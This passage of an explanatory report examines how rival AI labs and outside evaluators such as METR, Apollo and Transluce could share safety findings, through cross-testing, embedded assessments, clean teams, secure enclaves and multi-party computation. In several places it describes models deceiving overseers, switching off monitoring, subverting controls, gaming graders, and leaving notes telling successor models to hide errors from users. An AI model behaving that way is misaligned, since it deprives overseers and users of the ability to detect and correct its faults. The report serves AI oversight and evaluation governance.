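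Other outlets then changed the story in conflicting ways. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* and Rai's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* both described the companies as still negotiating, and Rai added that details might change. Both relied on The Information, whose headline described the near-deal as past. On 24 September, Ehsan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* reported that the deal had fallen through, citing a podcast that summarized other reporting and said the companies had abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan's explanation, that lawyers weighed an immediate commercial cost against a diffuse safety benefit, is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it.

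There is no good evidence that the talks resumed. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal on 15 September, reported that OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies were evidently still talking about safety, but the announcement came before The Information's report and is not evidence of new negotiations over testing. As of December 2026, the 2025 exercise is the only cross-evaluation between OpenAI and Anthropic with public results.

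Elon Musk has argued for testing on a much larger scale. In July he called for leading labs to review one another's models before release, with the government as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. In September he proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies all test each other's models, which he compared to having competitors mark your homework. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he admitted the other labs had not agreed. With eight companies, each round of models would need 56 sets of tests, and with nine it would need 72.

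### Direct testing compared with a go-between

| | Direct testing, as in 2025 | Testing or sharing through a go-between |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Tests in June and early July, reports in late August, all on models already released | Government institutes can test before release and report flaws at once |
| Depth | Public API with some filters relaxed | Some testers get unreleased models, prototypes of safeguards or internal data |
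| Legal risk | Terms of service, trade secrets, and antitrust law if talk turns to release plans | Subpoenas, and freedom-of-information requests to government bodies |
| Neutrality | Each tester competes with the lab it tests, and expects to be tested in return | Depends on who funds and controls the go-between |
| What the public learns | Named models, detailed results and sample transcripts | Usually summaries, often without names |

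Two willing labs can start quickly, since they need only their own tests and an API key. But labs have so far directly tested only rival models that customers were already using, and the 2026 draft would have kept that limit. Government institutes have tested models earlier. American and British testers examined OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024 and, according to NIST, gave OpenAI their findings before the release. Testers using an API also see far less than the four outside evaluators to whom OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to show source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Labs seem unlikely to give a competitor that access.

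A rival's staff have experience that most outsiders lack of finding and fixing the same faults in a model of similar power. They also have a commercial reason to look hard. But each lab knows the other will publish next, so both may prefer mild conclusions. The blunt criticism in the 2025 reports counts against that worry, but both labs saw the results in advance, and the public can't tell whether either softened its wording. Ehsan also warns that two dominant labs might certify each other's models and so put smaller competitors at a disadvantage without making anyone safer. Go-betweens have conflicts of interest too. The Forum's members control it, and some outside evaluators do other business with the labs they assess, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

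Ehsan considers liability the most serious legal argument. A rival's warning, like a lab's own report to CAISI, could later be used in court to show that the lab knew of a fault. Musk has said that the liability for releasing a model after such a warning "would be enormous". A lab therefore has a strong reason to act on a warning and an equally strong reason never to invite one, but the same is true of warnings that come through a go-between. Direct testing does carry a higher risk of breaching a competitor's terms, which is why the lawyers were needed in 2026.

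The 2025 exercise was more open than the mediated channels. Anyone can see which model failed which test, and often read the conversation in which it failed, whereas the Forum has not named any flaw that its members fixed after a warning. Publication also let every other lab learn from the results without having to join a group. Anthropic thinks that releasing the tests would spread the benefit with less effort, and it has published several, although a lab could then train its models to pass them. The published accounts of the 2026 draft do not mention whether the companies would have released their findings. If they had kept the results between themselves, other labs with the same flaws would not have been warned.

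## Can outside evaluators work inside several labs without leaking secrets between them?

Evaluators can probably keep one lab's documents and model outputs away from another, but they can't stop their staff from learning on the job. A tester who has watched one lab's model cheat in a new way will look for the same trick at the next lab. That experience makes an outside evaluator useful, but it also worries the labs, because the tester may also have learned a trade secret.

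### How evaluators become go-betweens

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own and how dangerous that might be. According to its website, it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it also works with UK AISI and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. METR's staff hold confidential information from several competitors and must decide what they can safely repeat, which is most of an intermediary's job, although METR, unlike the Forum, doesn't exist to carry warnings between labs.

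Knowledge from one project can also inform METR's judgement on the next. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it noted that it had received some of the non-public evidence through other collaborations.

METR (2026) says that, to help prevent leaks, it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows whose model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can read its outputs, and they work in a secret copy of METR's testing code. These measures helped METR earn SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an auditor checks the design of an organization's security controls but not how well they work over time.

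METR's rules also cover indirect leaks. Staff may repeat a METR finding that one lab's model outperformed another's, but they should not say in conversation that no lab is close to managing some task, because a listener could take that as a report on every lab's unreleased models. Confirming that METR does not have access to something also reveals information, and a bet on a public prediction market might too.

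### What the 2026 agreements allow

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access to a lab's internal systems and staff is comparable to an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit such evaluators, and Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

The first outside evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, though the two had not yet settled the terms. On 15 October Anthropic announced an agreement with METR, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the main terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company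 that analyses their internal workings). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes many of OpenAI's terms, and Transluce gives its own terms in full in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Lab and evaluator | What evaluators may see | What they may not see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Faculty | Under discussion in October; the work includes model evaluations and adversarial testing | Under discussion in October | Under discussion in October; Anthropic reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports |
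| Anthropic and METR | Six staff use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | METR; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six staff, for four months, see selected models, training data and monitoring records | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Apollo; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
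| OpenAI and METR | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Other training runs, in the first phase | Under OpenAI's September principles, METR controls its findings and OpenAI may protect sensitive information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | For six weeks, staff see a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected alignment tests | Anything further that OpenAI declines to show | Transluce; OpenAI may ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
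| OpenAI and Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not specified | Goodfire will publish some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to the September pledges. Anthropic is encouraging its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and it compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, whom a bank can't ask to leave, METR is there by invitation.

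METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

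OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

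Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, OpenAI must be involved before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may also tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe its own limits as essential to the deal.

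The limits may still be too tight for Apollo to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. In December Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) in EconoTimes, a minor outlet. Narrow access limits what an evaluator could carry to a rival lab, but it also leaves the evaluator with little to compare.

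### The dispute over publication

In October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Amodei had promised a month earlier that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". Both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, according to these sources, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

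The sources said the labs feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take proprietary information to competitors. One described two safeguards under discussion: having lab employees observe the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Reuters mentions no case of an evaluator passing a secret to a rival, so the labs seem to be anticipating leaks rather than reacting to one.

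Both companies disputed the account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it confirmed that it wanted to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it was seeking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent, so how much the evaluator could publish would depend on what counted as confidential.

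It is hard for evaluators to protect a lab's trade secret when the secret is also the evidence of a risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model learned to deceive its overseers because of the way the lab rewarded it during training. If the lab redacts the reward scheme, readers have to take the conclusion on trust. If the evaluator publishes the scheme, competitors learn in detail how the lab trains its models and which mistake to avoid.

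Terms for evaluators have improved since the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI staff escorted them, and the OpenAI laptops they used never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. METR at Anthropic, and Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI, can now explain publicly how redactions affect their conclusions.

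Other labs still learn less than the host does. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but a rival whose unreleased model has the same fault as OpenAI's will not learn about it from Transluce's report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also give the company time to fix problems before publication. That is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it also delays the information for competitors with the same flaw.

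### One flaw, two teams

Suppose an evaluator has one team at each of two labs. The first team notices that a model sometimes leaves notes telling later versions of itself to hide mistakes. A month later, the second team sees something similar in the other lab's model. If the evaluator follows METR's rule, neither team can read the other's transcripts, and each may treat the notes as an isolated oddity. Someone who had read both sets of transcripts would suspect that a training technique used by both labs was the cause.

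The example is close to a real one. UA.News describes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its successors to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Because OpenAI published the finding, any evaluator can now look for such notes elsewhere. Otherwise, only people who had worked inside OpenAI would have known to look.

The ban on simultaneous work that Reuters described would make this separation a rule. It apparently does not apply to whole organizations, since METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it applies to individuals, METR can keep its experience of both labs, but none of its evaluators will have current knowledge of more than one.

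An evaluator could ask both teams to enter what they find in a shared register under general categories, without naming the lab. Narrower categories would make common flaws easier to find but reveal more about the labs. Suppose, with invented figures, that each team records 20 oddities and that one flaw appears on both lists. An editor would have 400 pairs to compare. If the oddities fall evenly into 50 categories, about 8 of the 399 unrelated pairs will match by chance, and the editor will have to pick out the real match from about nine. With 500 categories, fewer than one pair would match by chance on average, so the editor would find the shared flaw almost at once. But a category that narrow might be "alters its own test results after training on web-browsing tasks", which reveals something about how the lab trains its models.

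Another compromise is a waiting period between labs, and OpenAI's protocols include "cool off periods". Delay works because information loses its value at different speeds. A launch date is worthless to a rival after the launch, while a training method may stay valuable for years. Knowledge of how models cheat remains useful for just as long, but no lab owns it. An evaluator who moves to a second lab after six months would bring that knowledge but fewer secrets that still matter. The delay doesn't help with an urgent flaw, which the second lab needs to hear about that week.

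For urgent flaws, an evaluator could let one or two senior people read both teams' findings without entering either lab. If they spotted a match, they could ask each team to run the same test, as government testers can, so that each lab heard only about its own model. The labs would have to trust these people a great deal. An unusual test can also hint at what turned up elsewhere, so the observers that labs want as protection against leaks would be well placed to pick up other labs' secrets.

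### Lessons that can pass without the secrets

Methods are the easiest thing to share between labs. METR shares its tasks and testing tools widely among its own staff and eventually publishes much of this work. Its time horizon measure estimates the length of task that a model can complete in about half of its attempts, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. Outsiders can use it to compare rival labs' models on one scale, and OpenAI included it among the outside tests of GPT-5. Labs also publish methods. For example, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers lessons on test design that other labs and evaluators can use.

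Evaluators can also share general findings between labs by describing the pattern and leaving out the details. Published joint work by Apollo and OpenAI shows that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' requests as reinforcement learning continues. Any lab that uses reinforcement learning can check for this effect without knowing how OpenAI designed its rewards.

METR has also assessed several labs at once. According to METR, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report. The report covers the risk that AI agents will intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. METR organized the findings by means (what harm agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity. It wrote a private report for each company and let the companies approve the use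 of non-public evidence.

The Frontier Risk Report is the clearest example so far of an outside evaluator pooling confidential safety information from rival labs, much as MITRE does with car makers' data. But with only four companies involved, one striking piece of evidence could easily identify its source. The companies' right of approval also lets any of them withhold the example that the other three most need.

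### Who pays, and who chooses

An evaluator also has to be neutral, because a lab will not trust one that depends on its rival. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, but it takes free model access and usage, which it also uses for research and engineering. This support has commercial value, and a lab could withdraw it. Transluce is working unpaid at OpenAI, which covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

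Faculty's position is more awkward. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic's own conditions require evaluators to be independent of the developer, which Punto Informatico says means, for example, not holding its shares or receiving its funding. Accenture seems unlikely to pass that test. In an open letter in September, evaluators argued that embedded assessors should have no other significant commercial business with the lab and called for protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

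OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi relays, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but OpenAI has asked the company to help debug training runs, which makes its role closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

Labs also choose who examines them. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team after screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI also has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each of them. Screening for conflicts could catch someone about to join a competitor, but it also gives OpenAI a chance to turn away a critic.

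Even unpaid evaluators want labs to invite them back. After investigating the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood stood by their findings but said that worry about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Auditors rarely admit this, and their admission is better evidence of the pressure than critics' suspicions. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. Private interviews would be impossible if a lab employee had to observe the evaluators at all times.

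The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent assessments. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in the standard. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose that a competitor owns part of them, but the standard does not expressly stop the competitor from controlling them. Evaluators' donors can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

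The gaps over jobs and ownership matter for secrecy as well as neutrality, because an assessor who is negotiating a job with a rival lab has a reason to leak secrets and someone to leak them to. A stricter standard could close these gaps. As Bak-Coleman points out, AEF-1 has no remedy for a lab's power over future access. Any evaluator that writes a harsh report risks not being invited back.

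## How can several labs' data be analysed without any lab seeing the others'?

Rival labs can hand their data to a small group of outsiders who promise to report only agreed results, or they can use special hardware or cryptography to get the results without anyone reading the data. Companies have long used the contractual method, known as a clean team, while the technical methods are newer. Employers in Boston have used one of them to pool payroll figures since 2015, and Google DeepMind used another in 2026 to let outsiders test one of its models. No group of frontier labs has publicly reported pooling safety findings in this way.

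### Clean teams

Clean teams are best known from mergers. Two companies that plan to merge remain competitors until the deal closes, so antitrust law restricts what they can tell each other. To find out how much money the merger would save, their managers appoint a clean team. Its members are usually outside consultants and lawyers, sometimes joined by retired employees or by staff who promise not to work on pricing or sales for a set period. The team reads both companies' contracts and price lists in a restricted data room and calculates the savings. Before the managers see the report, lawyers check that it doesn't reveal any one customer's price.

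Labs could use a clean team much as car makers use MITRE in PARTS. Suppose three labs each have transcripts in which a model switched off its monitoring software. The team could read all the transcripts, identify those that show the same behaviour, and tell the labs that it appeared in all three models after training on long computer tasks. The labs wouldn't have to define the behaviour in advance, because the team could notice unexpected patterns in messy text and ask a lab what a log entry means.

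But the team sees every lab's data, and a contract doesn't prevent a leak, though it lets a lab claim damages afterwards. Recruiting neutral staff would also be hard, because most people who can make sense of a frontier lab's transcripts have worked for one of the labs or might want to.

### Five requirements for a technical clean room

A data clean room replaces some of this trust in people with a controlled computing environment, where approved programs can analyse pooled data but nobody can copy it out. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to judge such systems. It defines structured transparency as enforcing rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing anything else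 about its contents.

They divide the problem into five requirements and illustrate them with a letter. The last column of the table applies each requirement to three labs that want to know how often their models have disabled monitoring.

| Requirement | For a letter | For the three labs |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | Whoever does the calculation cannot read a lab's records |
| Output privacy | Leaving private matters out of the letter | Nobody can work back from the total to one lab's count |
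| Input verification | The signature | Each lab can check that the others' counts are genuine |
| Output verification | The wax seal | Each lab can check that the total came from the agreed calculation |
| Flow governance | A safe that only the recipient can open | Nobody can change the question without every lab's consent |

Trask and colleagues use the framework to explain the problems with ordinary sharing. Whoever receives a copy of some information controls it from then on. It is also hard to share one fact without revealing others. Showing a driving licence to prove your age, for example, also reveals your address. Similarly, a lab that shows a transcript to prove a jailbreak works also reveals any training text it contains. An overseer, such as a clean team, can filter the information, but then the overseer knows more than anyone else and needs oversight too.

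Privacy also conflicts with verification, because the less a lab reveals about its tests, the harder it is for the others to check that the lab ran them. The framework doesn't determine which facts the labs should share. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the framework to AI and suggests that it could let small organizations audit information they have no access to.

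### How an enclave works

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip uses them to sign statements, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key that encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops.

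Suppose Lab A has 2,000 private jailbreak prompts, and Lab B wants to know how many of them work on its unreleased model. Lab A won't hand over the prompts, and Lab B won't hand over the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure for a developer and an outside evaluator that two labs could also use:

1. The labs agree on a program that feeds the prompts to the model and counts the failures. Each can give the other a fake version of its own material to write the code against.
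2. One lab rents a machine and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each lab asks for an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave is running. The statement contains a hash of each layer of software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It also contains a random number that the lab has just supplied, which shows that nobody is replaying an old statement.
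4. If the fingerprints match the software that both labs expect, they encrypt the prompts and the model so that only this enclave can read them, and send them in.
5. Both labs approve the final program, and the enclave runs nothing without both approvals.
6. The enclave releases only the agreed result, for instance that the model failed on 140 of the 2,000 prompts. It then shuts down.

A fingerprint is useful only if the labs know which software produces it. Ideally, the developers publish source code that anyone can rebuild into an identical copy with the same fingerprint. A lab can rebuild it itself or rely on someone it trusts, and one honest rebuilder who gets a different fingerprint is enough to reveal that the software has been swapped.

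Lab B may also want to hide parts of the program that runs its model, since the code can reveal how the model works. Trask and colleagues propose letting Lab B black out those parts only if the hidden code uses nothing but functions from an approved list. These functions perform calculations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none can send data out. Lab A can't read the hidden code, but it knows the code can't leak Lab A's prompts.

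Lab B can't fix the flaws from a count alone. But both labs would know the problem is real, and Lab A could decide whether to share some of the prompts through the Forum.

Labs that use an enclave must still trust the cloud company and the chip maker not to collude. That is awkward in AI because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest clouds, develop AI models themselves and belong to the Forum. Researchers have also published several attacks that break the protection of enclave chips, so a lab that loads its best model into one is relying on the manufacturer to have fixed the flaws in time.

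### Three trials with AI models

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software called PySyft, rehearsed the procedure with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the rehearsal used substitutes for the secret material. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud with an NVIDIA H100, a processor widely used for AI.

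OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial missed its main goal, which was to learn whether two organizations could agree on a calculation, because neither side had put real secrets at risk. Even with no secrets to protect and everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to move the data, run the test and return the result, so people accounted for about 96 per cent of the time. Participants asked for something as simple as the padlock that browsers show for a secure website.

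*Attestable Audits*, a 2025 University of Cambridge study by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, went further in making results checkable. In its design, the enclave puts the test score in a public log along with fingerprints of the model and the test. Users can later check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint as the one tested. This prevents a developer from cheating by submitting a cautious model for testing and selling a different one.

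Their prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The enclave ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud and had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed the model. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The compressed model got 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full model on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI. The compressed model gave toxic answers in 2.4 per cent of cases, compared with 2.6 per cent for the full model.

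The enclave handled 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while the GPU handled 202 a second at 12 cents per 100,000. At these rates, a study of 3 million tokens, enough for 10,000 short exchanges, would take the enclave about 19 days and cost $174. The GPU would finish in about four hours for less than $4.

Schnabl and colleagues describe the enclave as 21.7 times as expensive as a GPU, but by their own table it is about 48 times as expensive. The lower figure compares ordinary processors with the GPU and leaves out the enclave, which roughly doubles the cost again. Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, so the work no longer has to run on ordinary processors. OpenMined cites a slowdown of less than 5 per cent for the H100 in its reports, and NVIDIA claims in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* that its newer chips run at up to 98 per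 cent of normal speed, with as many as eight linked together. NVIDIA sells the chips, and neither OpenMined trial measured the slowdown independently. Even so, computing overhead no longer looks like a serious obstacle for a model that fits on a few GPUs.

In 2026, a developer and its outside evaluators both put real secrets into an enclave for the first time. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that outsiders had tested a Gemini Flash Lite model from Google DeepMind without seeing its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Developers guard weights closely because an advanced commercial model costs tens of millions of dollars to train, and because of national security and the risk of misuse, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025).

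The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran one of the tests. Its prompts came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran the other test, with private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

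Test questions often leak into training data. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. In AVERI's test, Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers, so the agreed output included the answers themselves rather than only a score.

In their November report, Trask and colleagues describe the trial's limits. Google's engineers could not rewrite all of the model's code using functions from the approved list, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly. Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation through its own services. AVERI therefore had to trust Google a good deal, even though the system was meant to protect AVERI's prompts from Google. Nothing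 suggests that Google abused this trust, but two rival labs would want a different cloud and somebody else to check the attestation.

| Trial | Model | Test | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI, 2024 | GPT-2 | 5 rows of public biology data | 28 minutes, almost all of it spent on agreeing and approving | The procedure worked, with no real secrets |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on a GPU | Lower accuracy than the full model, similar toxicity |
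| Google DeepMind with AVERI and with Singapore's institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size undisclosed | Unreleased prompts from MLCommons and Singapore | Not published | Both evaluations ran; the technical report gives no scores |

A grant of $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined's work on enclave testing gives some idea of the development cost. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*, a copy of a funder's records, lists the grant. Google's security, legal and engineering staff also worked on the 2026 trial, and Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger bottleneck than computing.

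All three trials combined one model with one party's tests. Several labs could use the same machinery to pool their records. Each lab would load its own, and all of them would approve the program that counts the failures, but nobody has publicly tried this. Labs could also use an enclave to evaluate each other's models. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, an enclave would have hidden each lab's test questions from the other, though both would still have needed to read the answers to catch grading mistakes.

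The largest frontier models raise a further problem because they run on clusters of many linked machines. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal how a model works, and the 2026 team has not yet tried such a cluster.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked with OpenMined to show that outsiders can query a non-public training dataset without direct access to it. A lab that found a poisoned document in its own data could use such a system to check whether its rivals had trained on the same document.

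### Adding up counts that nobody sees

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its own input secret. It uses only arithmetic and random numbers, so it needs no special chip or trusted outsider.

Suppose Labs A, B and C have seen 12, 7 and 20 failures of a certain kind and want to know the total. They agree to count modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits of any sum. Each lab splits its count into three shares. It picks two of them at random between 0 and 99, then chooses the third so that the three add up to its count modulo 100. Lab A, for example, picks 45 and 81, which add up to 126, or 26 modulo 100. Its third share must be 86, because 26 + 86 = 112, or 12 modulo 100. Each lab keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

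| | Share for Lab A | Share for Lab B | Share for Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's count, 12 | 45 | 81 | 86 |
| Lab B's count, 7 | 33 | 60 | 14 |
| Lab C's count, 20 | 72 | 19 | 29 |
| Sum, modulo 100 | 50 | 60 | 29 |

Each lab adds up the shares in its column and announces the sum. The three sums, 50, 60 and 29, add up to 139, which is 39 modulo 100, so the total is 39. Lab A has seen only one share of Lab B's count, 33, a random number that fits any count from 0 to 99 equally well. The method gives the right answer as long as the total is below 100, and the labs can use a larger modulus if they expect more failures.

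The total still reveals some information. Lab A can subtract its own 12 and learn that the other two labs had 27 between them. If Labs A and B share their counts, they can work out that Lab C had 20. With only two labs, the method is useless because each can subtract its own count from the total to get the other's. To compare failure counts privately, two labs need a third contributor or a different question, such as whether their combined count exceeds 30.

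Multi-party computation can add three numbers with almost no overhead, but more complicated calculations need many more messages between the parties. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate directly on encrypted data, needs fewer messages, but Trask and colleagues noted in 2020 that it requires heavy computing even for fairly simple tasks. Running a large model on thousands of prompts with either method would be far slower than in an enclave. Multi-party computation is suited to combining tallies that the labs have already made.

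### The Boston wage study

The best-known practical use is a study of the pay gap between men and women at Boston companies. The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure the gap, but few companies would show their payroll to anyone. Researchers at Boston University built a system that splits each employer's figures into pieces and masks them with random numbers, so that the council sees only combined results. They completed a pilot in June 2015, and by March 2016 the council had signed up 110 employers, according to Boston University's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity*.

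An early report covered 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned (Brown, *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*). A later round covered 156,000 employees, about 14 per cent of the area's workforce (Boston University, *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science*). The Boston Women's Workforce Council repeats the measurement every two years, and in December 2023 it announced a 30 per cent fall in the gap (Boston University, *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline*, 2023). Massachusetts now uses the same technique to collect pay data that employers must submit under state law (Boston University, *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close*).

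The Boston study shows that ordinary companies will repeatedly send sensitive figures through such a system, and that it can handle a large dataset. Labs would find the method harder to use. The employers report pay by job category, and the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis* compares the categories to those in American employers' reports to the federal government. AI labs have no such agreed categories for failures. A total across 110 employers reveals very little about any one of them, but a total across a few labs could reveal more. A survey every two years is also frequent enough for wages but not for jailbreaks. *PETs in Practice*, by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, notes that organizations still have relatively few case studies of the method to learn from.

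### Finding failures that two labs have in common

Two labs would have to compare records to learn whether they have seen the same failure, because counts can't show this. But each would rather not show the other its list of unpatched weaknesses. Private set intersection, also called private matching, lets them find the entries that appear on both lists while keeping the rest secret.

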